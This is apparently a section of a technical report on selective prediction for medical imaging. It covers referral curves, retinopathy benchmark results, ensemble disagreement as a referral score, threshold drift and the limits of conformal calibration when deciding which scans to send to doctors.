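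*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) separates human disagreement from the risk of a wrong decision. Suppose that keeping a harmful comment incurs a loss of 9, removing a harmless one a loss of 1, and a human review a loss of 0.6. If a comment has a 50% chance of being harmful, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, so the system should remove it without review. At a 10% chance, keeping and removing both have an expected loss of 0.9, so review is worthwhile. If these probabilities match the share of annotators who would call the comment harmful, the system should request review for a comment that 90% of annotators consider harmless, but not for one that divides them evenly.

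## Referring uncertain eye scans to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye and send patients with signs of serious disease to an ophthalmologist. A network that reads the photographs could report most results itself and refer the uncertain ones to a doctor. The referral rule needs an uncertainty score that ranks likely mistakes above correct readings, and a threshold above which a scan is referred.

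### Referral curves

A referral curve tests how well the uncertainty scores rank the scans. Researchers sort the test scans by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain share for referral, measure accuracy on the rest, and repeat this with shares of different sizes. Perfect uncertainty scores would bring accuracy to 100% once the share referred equalled the error rate, and random scores would leave accuracy unchanged. If accuracy falls as more scans are referred, more errors remain than if the same number of scans had been referred at random.

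A clinic can use the curve to find how many scans its doctors must review to reach a target accuracy, or what accuracy it can reach with the time its doctors have. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate on the answered scans, averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better, and a random score gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate.

The curve applies only if a clinic can rank a whole batch of scans before deciding which to refer. Patients usually arrive one at a time, so the clinic needs a fixed uncertainty threshold, and the share of new patients it refers then depends on their scores.

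### The retinopathy benchmark

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) provides a reusable version of this test. It extends *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), in which the most uncertain cases were also referred to an expert. For the 2022 benchmark, Band, Rudner and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, a US dataset, and tested them on another 42,670. The networks had to separate eyes with moderate or worse retinopathy, about 19% of the test set, from eyes with mild disease or none.

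Band and colleagues also tested two shifts in the data. In the first, they tested the networks on 2,929 photographs from APTOS, a noisier dataset from India with different patients and cameras. In the second, they trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease, the two most advanced grades.

The benchmark used the entropy of the averaged prediction as its uncertainty score, because both outcome noise and lack of knowledge can cause errors. It therefore compares kinds of ensemble but does not measure their disagreement separately. Each dropout network made five passes, and each ensemble had three networks. The rank-1 network in the table is a Bayesian relative of BatchEnsemble that draws its scalings from learned distributions. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the share of all errors on the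 Indian scans that were in the referred half, which would be 50% if scans were referred at random.

| Method | US accuracy, none referred | US accuracy, half referred | Indian accuracy, none referred | Indian accuracy, half referred | Indian errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 55% |
| Rank-1 network | 87.7% | 95.3% | 86.2% | 91.4% | 69% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 55% |
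| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 52% |

On US scans, every method in the table caught more than 80% of its errors, and the ensemble of dropout networks was the most accurate. On Indian scans, that ensemble was barely better than random referral. The deep ensemble and the rank-1 network both caught more errors, even though the rank-1 network shares its weights.

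The deep ensemble's accuracy also fell at higher referral rates, from 92.4% with half the Indian scans referred to 90.1% with 70% referred. Its most confident 30% of predictions were therefore wrong 9.9% of the time, while the next 20% were wrong only about 4% of the time.

The usual measure of diagnostic quality, the AUROC for separating diseased from healthy eyes, did not reveal this. Before any referrals, the deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.942 on the Indian scans and 0.903 on the US ones, so a clinic that checked only these figures would have concluded that the system worked well in India. After 70% of the Indian scans had been referred, the AUROC on the remainder was 0.674.

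The severity shift gave a different ranking. Every eye in that test had serious disease, so accuracy is the share of eyes that the network recognised as diseased. With half the scans referred, this share rose from 74.5% to 89.8% for the deep ensemble and from 86.4% to 99.5% for Monte Carlo dropout.

Band and colleagues also measured how well entropy separated shifted scans from familiar ones. For the Indian scans, the AUROC was 0.376 for dropout, 0.417 for the deep ensemble and 0.395 for the ensemble of dropout networks. All three are below 0.5, so the networks tended to be more certain about the unfamiliar scans than about familiar ones. For severe disease, dropout had the lowest AUROC of any method, 0.349, although its referral curve was among the best. A test of OOD detection can't replace a referral curve, because severe retinopathy often looks like a stronger form of moderate retinopathy,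 and a network can be confident about it and right.

### Disagreement as the referral score

More recently, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement itself in *Beyond Accuracy*, for which they assembled over 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets covering retinopathy, age-related macular degeneration (AMD) and glaucoma. Their "deep ensemble" is what this report calls a multi-head ensemble, because its five linear heads share one frozen network. Each head had its own random start and its own split of the data into training and validation sets. The table gives the AURC for a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs.

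| Score | Retinopathy | AMD | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability, one head | 0.167 | 0.126 | 0.078 |
| Standard deviation across 50 dropout passes | 0.178 | 0.128 | 0.078 |
| Entropy of the five heads' average | 0.165 | 0.142 | 0.078 |
| Standard deviation across the heads | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.106 |
| Mutual information between the heads | 0.216 | 0.172 | 0.132 |

For all three diseases, disagreement between heads was worse at ranking errors than one head's confidence. The same was true of the two other models Jebeli and colleagues tested, one of which was pretrained on retinal photographs. For retinopathy, even the best scores had limited value. No method could answer more than 6% of scans while keeping the error rate on those scans below 5%.

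*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* reports that variance across the networks and the top class probability both ranked errors better than mutual information did, even though the five networks were trained separately.

A likely reason is that disagreement misses errors on familiar but ambiguous images, which low confidence catches. Disagreement may still be useful for scans unlike the training data, but these comparisons measure how well a score finds errors of every kind.

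Direct comparisons between shared and separate weights are less complete. For outlining breast tumours on ultrasound, *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports average mutual information of 0.002 for dropout, 0.013 for a deep ensemble and 0.019 for the two combined. These figures measure how much the predictions disagree, not how well that disagreement would select cases for referral.

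*Reliable Radiologic Skeletal Muscle Area Assessment* used patients' CT scans and came closer to a triage rule. It tested dropout in one patient group to check that the link between uncertainty and measurement error did not depend on the method. Dropout took more computation at test time than the deep ensemble and gave slightly less accurate outlines, so the study used only the ensemble's uncertainty for triage in the other groups.

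*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy on brain tumour scans after withholding the most uncertain 5%. The result comes from one public dataset and, according to the paper, must next be tested on independent patients.

### Setting a threshold on familiar scans

Suppose a clinic receives 950 familiar scans and 50 unfamiliar ones, for instance from a new camera. It has set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar scans. The table compares a score with an FPR95 of 0.2 and one with an FPR95 of 0.9, the figure for plain heads on a ResNet-18.

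| | FPR95 = 0.2 | FPR95 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scans referred | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Unfamiliar scans referred | 40 | 5 |
| All scans referred | 87.5 | 52.5 |
| Unfamiliar scans accepted | 10 | 45 |

Referring 5% of scans at random would have let through 47.5 unfamiliar ones on average, so the second score is almost useless. But it sends fewer scans to the doctor, so anyone who looked only at the workload could think it was the more efficient system.

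The example assumes that familiar scans keep the same scores after deployment. If a new camera or population changes the scores, the threshold can refer too many or too few scans even when their ranking is unchanged. Suppose disagreement on familiar scans has an exponential distribution, and the clinic sets the threshold to refer the top 5%. The same threshold would refer 22% of scans if every score doubled and 0.25% if every score halved.

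In practice, thresholds have failed both by referring too many images and by allowing too many errors. In the thyroid study, the complete rule sent a radiologist 31% of images from the original dataset and 83.7% from an outside one. The rule also referred images with intermediate cancer probabilities, so disagreement does not account for the whole increase. Referring so many images may be cautious, but it saves radiologists little work.

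*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) applied a confidence threshold to the averaged predictions of several networks. The threshold was meant to give 95% accuracy on the answered eye scans:

| Dataset | Share answered | Accuracy on answered scans |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, held-out scans | 88% | 94.7% |
| JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% |
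| RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% |

The system referred more scans from the outside datasets, but not nearly enough. Part of the drop comes from strict scoring, which counted any prediction of a disease absent from the outside dataset as an error.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any score. To apply it to disagreement, the clinic measures disagreement on n familiar scans that it did not use for training and sorts the values. To refer at most a share α of new familiar scans, it sets the threshold at the value with rank

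k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 scans and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the system refers a new scan if its disagreement exceeds the 95th smallest value. If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls above the threshold is therefore at most 5%.

This argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration scans and the new scan would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but scans from a new camera or country may not. The guarantee also applies only to the share of familiar scans that the system refers. A random score would satisfy it too, even though it would accept 95% of familiar and unfamiliar scans alike.

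Conformal prediction is more commonly used to produce a set of possible diagnoses. The calibration score is then often one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. For a new scan, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is within the threshold, and it can refer the patient unless the list contains exactly one. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* uses such sets because dropout and similar methods lack conformal prediction's finite-sample guarantee.

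A 90% guarantee means that the set contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average. Accuracy on the scans that the system answers can be lower. If 30% of the sets contain both "healthy" and "diseased", those sets are always correct, so all the errors fall among the other 70%. The error rate on answered scans can then be 10/70, or about 14%.

Average coverage can also be high even when coverage is low for patients with the disease. If 80% of patients are healthy, coverage of 95% for healthy patients and 70% for those with the disease averages 90%.

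Jebeli and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and observed between 86% and 95% across diseases, models and methods. They drew the calibration scans at random from the same pool as the test scans, so exchangeability is plausible, but they did not test whether coverage holds if the population later changes. They also did not systematically measure the size of the prediction sets or the coverage for subgroups of patients.

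### Checks before deployment

None of these studies describes a deployed system that refers patients because members of a weight-sharing ensemble disagree. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three retinopathy systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and Aeye-DS. The first clearance followed a trial of 900 primary care patients in which the system had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. Those figures measure diagnostic accuracy and do not show whether a product uses disagreement internally.

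A deployer can first measure disagreement on unfamiliar scans that were not used for training or for choosing the threshold. Scans from another hospital or make of camera are a realistic choice. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does this for pathology slides, treating three hospitals with one make of scanner as familiar and two hospitals with other makes as unfamiliar. The deployer should count how many unfamiliar scans pass without referral at the threshold it will use, and test enough scans to estimate the rate precisely. If the system refers 40 of 50, the 95% interval for its true referral rate runs from about 67% to 89%.

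A small sample from the new population can also help choose the model's settings, as long as the final test uses different scans. Band and colleagues did this with 733 Indian scans, which they did not use for training. Accuracy on the Indian test scans, averaged over all referral rates, rose from 88.9% to 90.8% for dropout but did not improve for the deep ensemble.

The deployer should next compare disagreement with the confidence of a single model. For a fair comparison, the deployer should use each score to refer the same number of scans, then count the errors and unfamiliar scans among those referred. If using disagreement doesn't find more of them, the extra members are not improving referral. They may still improve diagnosis, but checking that requires a separate comparison.

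Both tests need repeating after every retraining, even if diagnostic accuracy has not changed. A new random start, a wider network or longer training can change the scale of disagreement, as widening did in Kirsch's MNIST experiment. The old threshold would then refer too many or too few scans.

After deployment, doctors can also read a random sample of the scans that the system accepted. In the worked example, a sample of 200 would include about two unfamiliar scans if the system used the better score, and nine or ten if it used the worse one. Doctors could not detect this difference from the number of referrals alone.
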